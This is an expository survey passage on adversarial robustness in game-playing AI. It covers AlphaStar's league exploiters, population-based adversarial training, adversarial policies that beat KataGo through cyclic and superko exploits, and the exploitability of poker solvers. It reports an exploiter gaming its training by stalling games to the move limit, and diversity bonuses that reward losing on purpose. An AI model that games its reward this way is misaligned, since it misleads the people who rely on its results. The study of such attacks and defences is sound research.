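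### AlphaStar's league

The largest test of the idea is AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near its own units. The game has many strategies that beat one another in cycles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of twelve learning agents that all start by imitating human players. As they train, the league keeps frozen copies of them as opponents, and it had almost 900 copies after 44 days.

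The three main agents, one for each of the game's races, are the ones the researchers wanted to make strong. They play 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against frozen copies from the whole league. The remaining 15% are against past exploiters that target the main agents and old versions that the agent can no longer beat. If there are none of these, the agent plays more self-play games instead.

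Three main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents. When an exploiter wins less than 20% of its games, it also plays earlier copies of the main agents, which gives it something to learn from. Once it beats all three main agents more than 70% of the time, or reaches its time limit, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to its original imitation of human play, so it has to find a new way to win.

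Six league exploiters train against all the frozen copies and look for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. The main exploiters do not target the league exploiters, so a league exploiter can succeed with a strategy that would be easy to counter. Each league exploiter has a 25% chance of being reset each time the league saves a copy.

Matchmaking decides how much each opponent counts. A main agent that beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$ meets that opponent with a probability proportional to

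$$f(x_B) = (1 - x_B)^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates the games on harder opponents. With $p = 1$, an agent that beats three opponents 50%, 90% and 100% of the time plays the first in 83% of these games, the second in 17% and the third never. Vinyals and colleagues chose this rule because a successful exploit is rare. An agent that trained against all 900 copies equally could lose every game to one of them and hardly notice.

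They then removed parts of the league to see what each contributed. These tests used one map, one race and shorter training. They measured strength as an Elo rating against a set of test agents. They measured exploitability by population performance, which compares whole leagues when each side plays its best mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Population performance |
|---|---|---|
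| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

In this test, adding the exploiters raised the scores for both robustness and strength. Under the paper's rating formula, the 284-point gain in strength means winning about 67% of games against the version trained without them, a smaller advantage than a chess player might expect.

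The choice of test agents favoured the full league. Seventeen of them had trained without any exploiters and followed strategies picked by hand, so they are a reasonable held-out test. The other forty were early agents from a full league, half of them league exploiters. An agent that trained against league exploiters had practised against similar opponents, even if it had never played these particular ones. The ratings combine results against both groups, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with this kind of opponent.

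Another of these tests supports mixing in ordinary games. It used only main agents and measured forgetting by the lowest win rate against any past version, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half of each | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced strong agents that forgot how to beat some of their predecessors. Training only against past versions prevented the forgetting but produced agents that scored almost 250 points lower. Combining the two methods avoided both problems.

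In the full run, the final agents were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players, compared with 84% for the imitators they started from. Their results against the seventeen held-out strategies also improved steadily. This is good evidence that general play improved, but it does not show how much the exploiters contributed.

The evidence on exploitability is weaker. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the matches do not directly measure how well it would resist opponents who could play it repeatedly and study it. They stopped an earlier round of testing when AlphaStar was no longer anonymous. They also report that the main exploiters did worse as training went on, and take this as a sign that the main agents had become more robust. It could also mean that the exploiters were failing to find weaknesses that remained. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware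 League Training Method for StarCraft II*, which modifies the league, reports that exploiters trained to pursue specified goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's exploiters. If so, AlphaStar's exploiters probably missed weaknesses that a different design would have found.

The exploiters' range of strategies also depended on human play. In the simplified tests, an agent that learned without any human games reached an Elo of only 149. Every reset returned an exploiter to imitating human play, so it began searching for weaknesses with strategies that people already use. That is sensible preparation for human opponents, but it provides little evidence of how the trained agent would handle strategies that no human would try.

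### Faster exploiters may look in the wrong places

League training takes a lot of compute, and the exploiters slow it down. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) note in *Minimax Exploiter* that as the main agent improves, its exploiters take longer to find a way to win. They give the exploiter access to the main agent's estimate of how well it is doing in each position. When that estimate is low, the exploiter receives a small extra reward immediately instead of having to wait for the end of the game.

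This extra reward made exploiters learn faster in tic-tac-toe and Connect 4, but it points them towards weaknesses that already show up in the main agent's ratings. The worst weaknesses are often positions that the agent rates as winning for itself, and the reward steers exploiters away from these. Bairamian and colleagues tested an exploiter that relied entirely on its opponent's ratings. In tic-tac-toe, where those ratings were perfect, it did as well as the main version. In Connect 4, where the opponent looked only three moves ahead, it never learned to play and lost most of its games. The researchers avoid this by giving the ratings little weight, at most a tenth in these games, so the actual result can still outweigh them.

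### Training against a population of adversaries

AlphaStar's league has so many parts that it is hard to tell how much the number of exploiters matters. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) tested that factor separately. Gleave and other researchers had previously trained adversaries to beat self-play agents in simulated robotics games, then retrained the losing agents against those adversaries. The retrained agents resisted the adversaries they had practised on, but they were as vulnerable as before to new ones and did worse against ordinary opponents. Czempin and Gleave conjectured that the retraining had failed because the agents had seen too few different adversaries.

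Czempin and Gleave train one protagonist against $n$ opponents that differ only in their random starting points. Training alternates between two phases: the opponents train against a frozen protagonist, then the protagonist trains against all the frozen opponents. Each agent trains for 25 million steps. Czempin and Gleave then freeze the protagonist and train new adversaries against it for up to 50 million steps. They measure robustness by how long a new adversary must train before it outscores the protagonist.

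The experiment used a zero-sum form of laser tag in which players lose a point when hit. A new adversary needed fewer than 15 million training steps on average to learn to beat agents trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to beat an agent trained against 80 opponents. Agents trained against larger populations generally took longer to beat, though the results were noisy and each increase in population size helped less than the one before.

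The ranking of the two methods reversed when the adversaries trained for longer. Adversaries eventually beat the protagonists on average, whatever the size of the population. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after 20 million steps, so the self-play agents looked more robust by the end of the experiment. Czempin and Gleave suspect that adversary training was unstable against self-play agents, some of which happened to be hard to attack.

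The second game was Simple Push, in which two players compete to be near a target that only one of them can identify. Adversaries could not beat self-play agents until the researchers added a channel for sending each other meaningless messages. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but an adversary could use them to confuse an imperfect one. Training against a population of opponents made the uninformed player much more robust, and an adversary then needed at least as much training as its victim to beat it. Two opponents worked as well as sixteen. Czempin and Gleave think this is because Simple Push allows only a few broad strategies, while laser tag allows many variations.

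A protagonist with $n$ opponents takes $n + 1$ times as much training as a self-play agent. In laser tag, 81 times the training made the attack take less than twice as long. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile, since a developer often has far more computing power than an attacker and can limit access to the finished system. They claim only that the method defends against attackers with few resources. If the number of opponents has to grow with the number of possible strategies, the method would be hopeless for Go.

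The new adversaries were held out from training, but they used the same learning algorithm as the training opponents and differed only in their random starting points and their victim. Czempin and Gleave expected the defence to work partly because a new adversary would probably resemble one of the old ones. An attacker that used a different method might not resemble any of them, and Czempin and Gleave say that other attacks might succeed.

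### Diversity is a proxy too

Eighty opponents with different random seeds may all learn much the same strategy, which would waste most of the training. Many versions of PSRO therefore reward a new strategy for being different as well as for winning. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the usual measures of difference can mislead.

Those measures describe each strategy by its list of payoffs against the current opponents. The "gamescape" of a collection is the set of all payoff lists that its mixtures can produce, and a collection counts as more diverse when its gamescape is larger. Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither necessary nor sufficient for lowering population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture in the collection.

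Suppose a variant of rock-paper-scissors also lets a player resign, which loses 1 point to any move, and the only current opponent always plays rock. A collection of "always rock" and "always paper" earns between 0 and 1 against that opponent. Replacing "always rock" with "always resign" widens the range to between −1 and 1, which enlarges the gamescape. But the best mixture of rock and paper loses at most 0.33 points a game to any opponent, whereas the best the new collection can do is play paper every time, which loses 1 to scissors. Yao and colleagues warn that rewarding varied payoffs can encourage agents to lose on purpose.

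Yao and colleagues' alternative compares the actions strategies take instead of the payoffs they get. A new strategy gets a bonus for its distance from every mixture of the existing ones, measured by the probability of each sequence of actions. Adding such a strategy enlarges the set of available mixtures, which cannot raise population exploitability. They also prove that when their version of PSRO converges, it has found an equilibrium, and report that its strategies were much less exploitable than those from other versions.

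The guarantee is only that the bonus does no harm. "Always resign" is also far from any mixture of rock and paper, so it would earn the new bonus too, without lowering population exploitability. A large game has far more pointless ways to be different than useful ones, and the trainer has to rely on the reward for winning to keep the pointless ones out. To check whether the added variety helped, the trainer still has to measure exploitability. In a large game that means training another best response, as *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out, so the trainer may end up judging the variety of the exploiters with another exploiter of the same kind.

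### Four questions that divide the three views

The case for training against many exploiters depends on repairs generalising, so that a system that learns to stop enough exploits also becomes harder to beat with new ones. Those who expect overfitting think each repair will leave the next weakness open. The laser tag results partly support both views, since the repairs slowed new adversaries but did not stop them. Researchers have tested the same question in Go by repeatedly attacking and retraining a far stronger program.

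Whether lower exploitability means better play seems to depend on the game and on how far the players still are from equilibrium. In AlphaStar's simplified tests, robustness and strength rose together, but in Leduc poker the less exploitable method won less from fixed opponents. The question matters most to those who want to minimise $E$ directly.

All the exploiters in this section were rewarded for winning under fixed rules. It is much less clear whether an exploiter stays useful when it also writes the tasks and is rewarded when the learner fails, since faulty tasks may earn it as much reward as valid ones.

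The views also differ on whether independent checks are enough. If they are, a trainer can use almost any weakness score and stop when held-out results get worse. But a check is independent only if it can find weaknesses that the training exploiters could not, and changing the random seed may not make that possible.

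## Whether fixing known exploits protects against unknown ones: evidence from Go

Go should be a good place to look for robustness, because its best programs are far stronger than any human and its rules leave little doubt about who has won. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, each trying to surround more territory than the other. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its liberties, and a player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

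Most of the experiments use KataGo, a free program that learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search tries out continuations before each move. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates per move. With one visit, it plays straight from the network without looking ahead. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that a KataGo network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to play better than the best humans.

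### The cyclic attack

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an exploiter in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the exploiter's own moves as training data. When the exploiter searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker therefore must be able to run the network on any position, but does not need to see its weights.

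The exploiter started from random play and would at first have lost almost every game to the latest KataGo, which makes learning difficult. The researchers therefore trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then moved to later versions and more search as its win rate rose. The exploiter could also learn from lost games, because KataGo's training method trains a network to predict details such as who will own each point of the board.

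The first exploit this training produced took advantage of the computer scoring rules. The exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter's stray stones were still in KataGo's territory. The rules gave KataGo no credit for that territory. The researchers patched KataGo to pass only when doing so would not change the result, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 of its next games. When they repeated the training against the patched program, it produced a completely different exploit, the cyclic attack.

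In the cyclic attack, the exploiter builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. It then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside and captures it. KataGo has plenty of time to save the ring by capturing the small group inside. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It still lost 72% of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the exploiter took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

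The exploiter is otherwise bad at Go. According to *Human games*, a web page about the project, the researcher Tony Wang, a Go novice, beat it convincingly. The exploiter was at some disadvantage because it predicted his moves as if he were KataGo. But a person can easily see that the inner group needs capturing, and the exploiter has few other ways to win. KataGo beats professionals, the exploiter beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the exploiter, so even at this level Go is partly cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors.

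People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the exploiter's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects the cause is how the network counts liberties. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board exchanges information mainly with its neighbours. A simple way to count liberties is to pass running totals along connected stones. This works when the stones form a branching chain, but in a ring the totals can circulate and include the same liberties more than once. When Wu edited such positions to break the ring but left the rest of the fight unchanged, the misjudgement disappeared. He estimates that large rings in real danger of capture occur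 naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so self-play does little to train the network in a better method.

In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu added that he had found the same misjudgement in other Go programs in 2020 or 2021. So the weakness was known from individual positions well before anyone had an exploiter that could reliably produce such positions.

### Training on hand-made positions

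In December 2022, Wu set a small share of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions in which the cyclic attack is already under way. The share was 0.08% at first and later grew to a few tenths of a percent. In the forum thread, he reported that the network had improved mainly in positions close to the final capture, and he expected it to remain exploitable by anyone who set up the attack earlier.

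By May 2023, the original exploiter won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different version of the same attack. The extra training took 1,155 GPU-days (one GPU-day is the work one V100 graphics processor does in a day).

Tseng and colleagues carried on the contest with later networks. The table shows how often the exploiters won.

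| KataGo network | Exploiter | KataGo's visits | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repairs | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic from the previous round | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
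| May 2024 | Newest cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Newest cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift exploit, which does not involve rings, the exploiter sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, makes that recapture illegal, and a group of the exploiter's that had looked dead comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. To encourage a different kind of attack, the researchers had started this exploiter from an early stage of the original one's training, before it had discovered the cyclic attack.

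The gift exploiter also learned to exploit a loophole in its own training by dragging games out to the 900-move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. At one point, 59% of its training games ended this way. The researchers cut the share to 22% by counting these games as losses, then to zero with a heavier penalty. Without these changes, some of the exploiter's training victories might have depended on the move limit rather than a weakness in KataGo.

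In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift exploiter and the newest cyclic exploiter to KataGo's training. By May, both exploiters had almost stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic exploiter, which builds a larger, oblong ring, and it won more than half its games even with KataGo at 65,536 visits. Pelrine could copy its strategy by hand, and on his third attempt he used it to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

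Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that much more training of this kind might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. The May 2024 network had received 4.7 times as much of it as the May 2023 network, measured by game data. Yet the newest exploiter took only 293 GPU-days of additional training and won a larger share of its games. The comparison is not entirely fair, because this exploiter began from one that had already learned to beat a repaired KataGo, but a real attacker could have the same head start.

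### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer gave only a tiny share of training to the attack, using positions that he and other players had thought of. Tseng and colleagues tested whether a more determined effort would succeed. Starting with the 2022 network and the original exploiter, they trained the network to beat the exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the new network, and repeated this nine times.

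In each defence, 18% of the games were against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter and the rest were self-play. The researchers chose this mixture after preliminary tests on stored game data. The network often became much weaker against its former self when at most 80% of the data came from self-play, and it learned to beat the exploiter more slowly when at least 95% did.

Every defender quickly learned to beat the exploiter it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. Each also kept beating the earlier exploiters, probably because their games were still in its training data. A trainer who tested the ninth defender against these exploiters would have concluded that it was close to safe.

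The researchers then trained three more exploiters against this defender, none of which it had met in training:

| Exploiter | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Cost as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | The eighth exploiter | not given | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| First separate test | An early stage of the original exploiter | 81% | 4% | not given | 5% |
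| Second separate test | The original exploiter | 91% | 5% | not given | 9% |

The two separate exploiters had no access to the eight intermediate defenders, so they better represent an outside attacker. The low win rates at 4,096 visits are encouraging for the defence, since the original exploiter had won 97% of games against the 2022 network with that much search. The separate exploiters' wins against the defender at 512 visits do not come simply from searching more than KataGo, because they still won more than half their games there with only 64 visits of their own.

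All three exploiters use rings, but the rings differ in size, position, and especially the shape of the group inside. The exploiter from the first separate test, for example, leaves many of its stones open to immediate capture and gets the defender to build its ring partly out of shapes that are normally very hard to cut. It then threatens to cut one of them. The defender protects that connection when it should capture some of the exposed stones, and loses the entire ring on the next move. A human player would find all the versions about equally easy to defend against, but the network had to learn each one more or less separately.

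### A network without convolutions

If Wu's explanation is right, a different type of network might not have the weakness. Tseng and colleagues therefore replaced the convolutions with a vision transformer, which can directly combine information from distant parts of the board, and trained it from scratch by self-play. They estimated that at 65,536 visits it was slightly stronger than any human in history. It also won two of three games against professionals.

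Even the original exploiter, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against this network, won 2.5% of its games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits, again using rings.

The researchers also built a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the whole position is easier to see. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White an average 80% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring cut that figure to under 2%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly.

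Convolutions are therefore not necessary for the weakness, although they may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues mention ResTNet, a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. It was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable. The other half of Wu's explanation, that dangerous rings are too rare in self-play, fits the transformer result well. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR.AI, also lists self-play as a possible cause, along with the strategic structure of Go.

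Ordinary self-play did not remove the weakness. As the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison grew stronger, they lost more often to the original exploiter. This does not prove that they became more exploitable, because the exploiter was trained against strong networks and may not be able to beat weak ones. Wang and colleagues found that exploits which worked on later versions of KataGo transferred poorly to an early version.

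### How much did the repairs achieve?

For exploitability, the answer is an overstated gain. Take KataGo at 4,096 visits. Between the 2022 network and the May 2024 one, the original exploiter's win rate fell from 97% to zero. But the newest exploiter beat the May 2024 network 75% of the time, and a best response would do at least as well. The worst-case rate of losses therefore fell by at most 25 percentage points, however exploitable the 2022 network really was. The ninth defender lost 59% of its games to the last exploiter, so its improvement was at most 41 points. (Sampling error could shift these limits slightly.)

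The repairs could hardly have made KataGo more exploitable, since the 2022 network already lost at least 97% of games to its best response and had only about 3 points left to lose. The rise in the exploiters' win rates from 47% to 65% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo declined, because each figure is for a different exploiter and is only a lower bound on the best response's win rate. The repairs also didn't create the gift exploit. After Tseng and colleagues reported it, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

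The amount of computation an attacker needs is a more useful measure here than worst-case losses, because a perfect player might beat all of these networks every time. The newest attack on KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days, including all the computation inherited from earlier exploiters, compared with 2,223 for the original attack. But KataGo's own training had also grown, so Tseng and colleagues estimate that the attack's computation barely changed as a percentage of the defender's, from 10% to 9%.

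The nine rounds protected KataGo better. The last exploiter and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days in total to train and still did worse at 4,096 visits than the original exploiter had against the 2022 network. The two separate exploiters stopped improving before they could win regularly at that level of search. At 256 visits, however, the first of them won over 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat the unrepaired KataGo. The defence seems to have considerably increased the compute needed to attack KataGo when it searches deeply, but not when it searches little.

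The 4% win rate at 4,096 visits understates the defender's weakness. The last exploiter won 59% of its games under the same conditions, although it too had trained only against opponents with 512 visits or fewer. Such training runs are also erratic. The original exploiter made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search, and the separate exploiters might have done the same with more training.

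### Strength in ordinary games

The repaired KataGo networks show no sign of having become weaker in general play. The December 2023 and May 2024 networks are both superhuman at 64 visits, and the later one is slightly stronger. This is little evidence about the effect of the repairs, because ordinary training probably accounts for the improvement. More than 99% of the self-play games in this period were not aimed at rings.

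The nine-round defender became weaker than the 2022 network it started from. At 4,096 visits it lost 66% of its games to that network, a difference Tseng and colleagues put at 107 Elo points. If the goal is to beat strong programs of that kind, this is a reversal, since results against the exploiters improved while results against the old network got worse. It would make no difference against human players, because the defender is still far stronger than they are.

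The games against exploiters may not explain the whole loss. To simplify the work, the researchers also switched off several features of KataGo's normal training, such as handicap games, and used only one set of rules. In preliminary tests, though, a larger share of exploiter games made the network weaker, which suggests that these games can cause such a loss. Either way, the loss is modest for a network that trained so heavily against opponents who play bad Go, and the self-play games probably prevented a larger one.

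### Why the repairs did not spread further

Tseng and colleagues blame too little variety in training and poor generalisation from one ring to another. These problems reinforce each other. Once an exploiter finds a ring that works, training does little to push it towards others. The cyclic exploiter that beat the December 2023 network, for example, built almost the same inner shape every time. The defender then learns about that shape. But as Wu pointed out when he began adding ring positions, there are many tactically distinct cases, and some were harder for the network to learn than others.

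Wang and colleagues looked for the weakness inside the network by comparing its internal signals on a ring position with those on the same position after one stone was changed to break the ring. The signals differed clearly in a few channels of the 26th layer. A KataGo network that had trained on ring positions differed from the older one in the same channels and in a similar way. This suggests that training changed the right part of the network, even though it did not produce a rule that works for every ring.

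There is some evidence that the repairs generalised. In the nine-round experiment, each of the first four defenders did better than the one before against the cyclic exploiter that Tseng and colleagues had trained to beat KataGo's December 2023 network. None of the defenders had played this exploiter before. The improvement stopped after the fourth round, however, and an exploiter borrowed from another network is a weak test. If it cannot steer its opponent into the right position, it will lose whether or not the weakness is there. The gift exploiter, for example, won no games against the 2022 network, even at four visits, although older KataGo networks misjudge the positions it aims for.

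Board size may matter too. The new exploiters' attacks did not work on boards smaller than 11 by 11, which have far fewer positions to learn. That fits the idea that a defence can succeed by covering nearly every position, but the exploiters had also practised much less on small boards.

Tseng and colleagues are fairly hopeful about covering many more attacks, because defending against any fixed exploiter took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defences used 282 GPU-days and the attacks 5,114, about 18 times as much. A faster way of finding attacks would therefore allow many more rounds with the same compute. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the network's internal signals directly, without needing a sequence of moves that causes the failure. They also suggest PSRO and other methods that look for equilibria during training.

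They also suggest continually updating the program while an exploiter is learning to beat it. This might work for a program that people can reach only through a server. It would not protect KataGo, because anyone can download a copy, freeze it and practise against it in private.

These win rates apply only to networks up to May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left out a larger type of network that KataGo began releasing that month, because running it would have required changes to their software. KataGo's developers have since announced several stronger networks on its training page, most recently in April 2026, without mentioning ring positions. The ratings on that page come from games between KataGo networks. Such games would show little of this weakness if dangerous rings are still as rare in them as they were in self-play.

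## Whether lower exploitability means better play: evidence from poker

In Go, researchers could only estimate how exploitable KataGo was. Two-player limit hold'em is barely small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Researchers can train a poker program to reduce one measure of weakness, compute its true exploitability, and play it against ordinary opponents. This gives measured weakness $M$, exploitability $E$ and general play $V$ for the same program.

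In limit hold'em, each player holds two private cards, five shared cards appear in stages, and the players bet in four rounds with fixed bet sizes. Researchers measure winnings in milliblinds, or thousandths of a big blind. A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, and professionals estimate that a strong player should win at least 50 per hand.

### Solving a smaller game

The game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, which for years was far too many to solve directly. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, describes the usual workaround as abstraction, solving and translation.

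Abstraction makes a smaller game by merging similar hands. The programmer ranks hands by how strong they are likely to be once all the cards are dealt, then divides them into groups called buckets. A player in the smaller game knows only which bucket a hand belongs to, so must play all the hands in a bucket alike. With ten buckets at each stage, the game shrinks from about $10^{14}$ decision points to 57 million. After solving the smaller game, the program plays real poker by looking up the bucket of its hand.

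The usual solver is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which works as follows:

1. Give each player a starting strategy, such as choosing every action equally often.
2. At each decision point, calculate how much more each action would have earned than the current strategy does, weighted by how likely the opponent and the cards are to lead there.
3. Add the result to a running total for that action, which is its regret.
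4. In the next round, choose each action with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative totals as zero. If no total is positive, choose all the actions equally often.

If $R(a)$ is the regret of action $a$ and $R^+(a)$ is the larger of $R(a)$ and zero, the new strategy is

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)}$$

For example, if the totals are −2 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, the player never folds, calls a quarter of the time and raises the rest. After $T$ rounds, a player's average regret is at most

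$$\frac{\Delta\, |I| \sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and worst payoffs, $|I|$ is the player's number of decision points and $|A|$ is the largest number of actions at any of them. By the folk theorem, the average strategies therefore approach an equilibrium, and four times as many rounds halve the bound.

This guarantee applies to the smaller game. CFR lowers $M$ for a set $D$ containing every opponent who sorts hands into the same buckets as the program. A real opponent can distinguish hands that the buckets merge, so the program's true exploitability may be much higher.

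### Computing the true best response

Until 2011 nobody could say how much higher. Visiting every state of limit hold'em once would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, cut the work to 76 days on one processor, or just over a day on 72, with four changes:

- The program walks through the game as an onlooker would see it, with no private cards showing, and handles all of a player's possible hands together. There can be 1,326 of these, and the opponent's strategy is the same whichever one the player holds, so the program looks it up once instead of 1,326 times. The researchers estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
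- At the end of a hand, the program sorts the private hands by strength. It can then keep running totals of the opposing hands that are weaker or stronger, instead of comparing every pair. This was 7.7 times faster.
- Positions that differ only in the names of the suits count as one, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller.
- The rest of the game after the first betting round splits into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve at the same time.

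They used the method on more than three dozen strategies, including seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table lists each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, and its exact exploitability, both in milliblinds per hand.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | −1 | 141 |
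| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper was at least as good in matches as three less exploitable programs, two of which were less than half as exploitable. PULPO, the second most exploitable program here, won the competition's bankroll event, which rewards total winnings against all the entrants. Its designers had deliberately accepted more exploitability for better results against weak opponents. The two programs that lost most to Rockhopper were both more exploitable than it was, so exploitability had some relevance. But it was a poor guide to who would win, since it ranged from 135 to 399 among the five programs that finished within 10 milliblinds of each other.

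The same measurements eased a worry about abstraction. In 2009 Waugh and other researchers found "abstraction pathologies" in toy poker games, where dividing the buckets more finely produced much more exploitable strategies. Finer buckets let the program express better strategies, but they also change the opponent it trains against, and the new equilibrium may not be one of the better strategies. In limit hold'em, Johanson and colleagues found that larger abstractions gave steadily less exploitable strategies with all four bucketing methods they tried. The pathologies are possible in principle but seem uncommon in the abstractions people used for this game.

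To make some of its strategies more aggressive for a 2008 match against human professionals, the University of Alberta's poker group trained them in a version of the game that paid the winner of each hand a little extra. Surprisingly, these strategies were slightly less exploitable in the real game. In a later test, a 7% bonus lowered exploitability from 267 to 261, so solving the smaller game exactly was not the best way to reduce exploitability in the real one. The researchers suggest that the distorted payoffs hid some of the errors introduced by the buckets.

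### Overfitting to the smaller game

The 2011 measurements also showed that running CFR for longer could make a strategy more exploitable in the real game. Exploitability in the smaller game kept falling, as expected in theory, but in the real game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose.

Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, report exploitability in the real game for two abstractions of almost the same size. The first has ten buckets at each stage. With it, exploitability reached a low of 277 milliblinds a hand after about 45 minutes on a 48-core computer, then climbed to 305. The second has 9,000 much finer buckets, but players forget which buckets their hand was in earlier. With this one, exploitability fell to 241 within the first hour and ended at 289.

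Exploitability rises after each low point, so this is a reversal by that measure. Both quantities are exact, so a better exploiter could not have changed the result, whereas in Go it might have. Plotting one quantity against the other would show the bend that extremal Goodhart predicts. The early rounds of CFR remove large mistakes that any opponent could exploit. The later rounds presumably fit the strategy more closely to an opponent with the same blind spots.

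True exploitability rose moderately, by about 10% in one abstraction and 20% in the other. A trainer could have avoided the rise by checking true exploitability during training and stopping at the low point, though each check took 76 processor-days. The resulting strategy would still have been exploitable for 277 or 241. To find out whether the same buckets allowed a less exploitable strategy, the researchers had to change the opponent.

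### CFR-BR

Their new method, CFR-BR, leaves the program in the smaller game but gives its opponent full knowledge of the cards. In each training round, the program updates its strategy with CFR, and the opponent replies with a true best response. Training therefore reduces the program's real exploitability.

The convergence proof needs only one new step. In the folk theorem, the two players' regrets add up to the total error. The best-responding opponent has no positive regret, because in every round it has already done as well as any strategy could. Only the program's regret remains, so after $T$ rounds the error is at most

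$$\varepsilon = \frac{\Delta\, |I_1| \sqrt{|A_1|}}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $|I_1|$ and $|A_1|$ count the program's decision points and actions in the smaller game. The exploitability of its average strategy is then within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any strategy with those buckets can achieve.

CFR-BR also gives a probabilistic guarantee for the latest strategy, which ordinary CFR does not. Since the average shortfall over all rounds is at most $\varepsilon$, no more than a fraction $p$ of the rounds can have a shortfall above $\varepsilon/p$. If training stops at a random round, the shortfall therefore has at least a 90% chance of being at most $10\varepsilon$. The program then doesn't have to store its average strategy, which halves the memory it needs.

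Computing a full best response in every round of training would take far too long, so Johanson and colleagues used a hybrid opponent. For the first two betting rounds, the opponent learns by CFR, as the program does. For the last two, the computer draws one set of shared cards, works out the opponent's best response from there, uses it to update the program, and then discards it. Storing the hybrid takes about 1 gigabyte, compared with 140 terabytes for an opponent that uses CFR throughout and has no buckets. With the hybrid, the guarantee for the latest strategy no longer applies, but in practice that strategy did about as well as the average one.

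The first test of the method used a two-round version of hold'em small enough to solve with an unrestricted CFR opponent. With five buckets, ordinary CFR produced a strategy exploitable for 144 milliblinds a hand. Training against the unrestricted opponent reduced this to 81, and CFR-BR reached the same figure.

In full limit hold'em, the results were:

| Abstraction | CFR, lowest exploitability | CFR, final | CFR-BR |
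|---|---|---|---|
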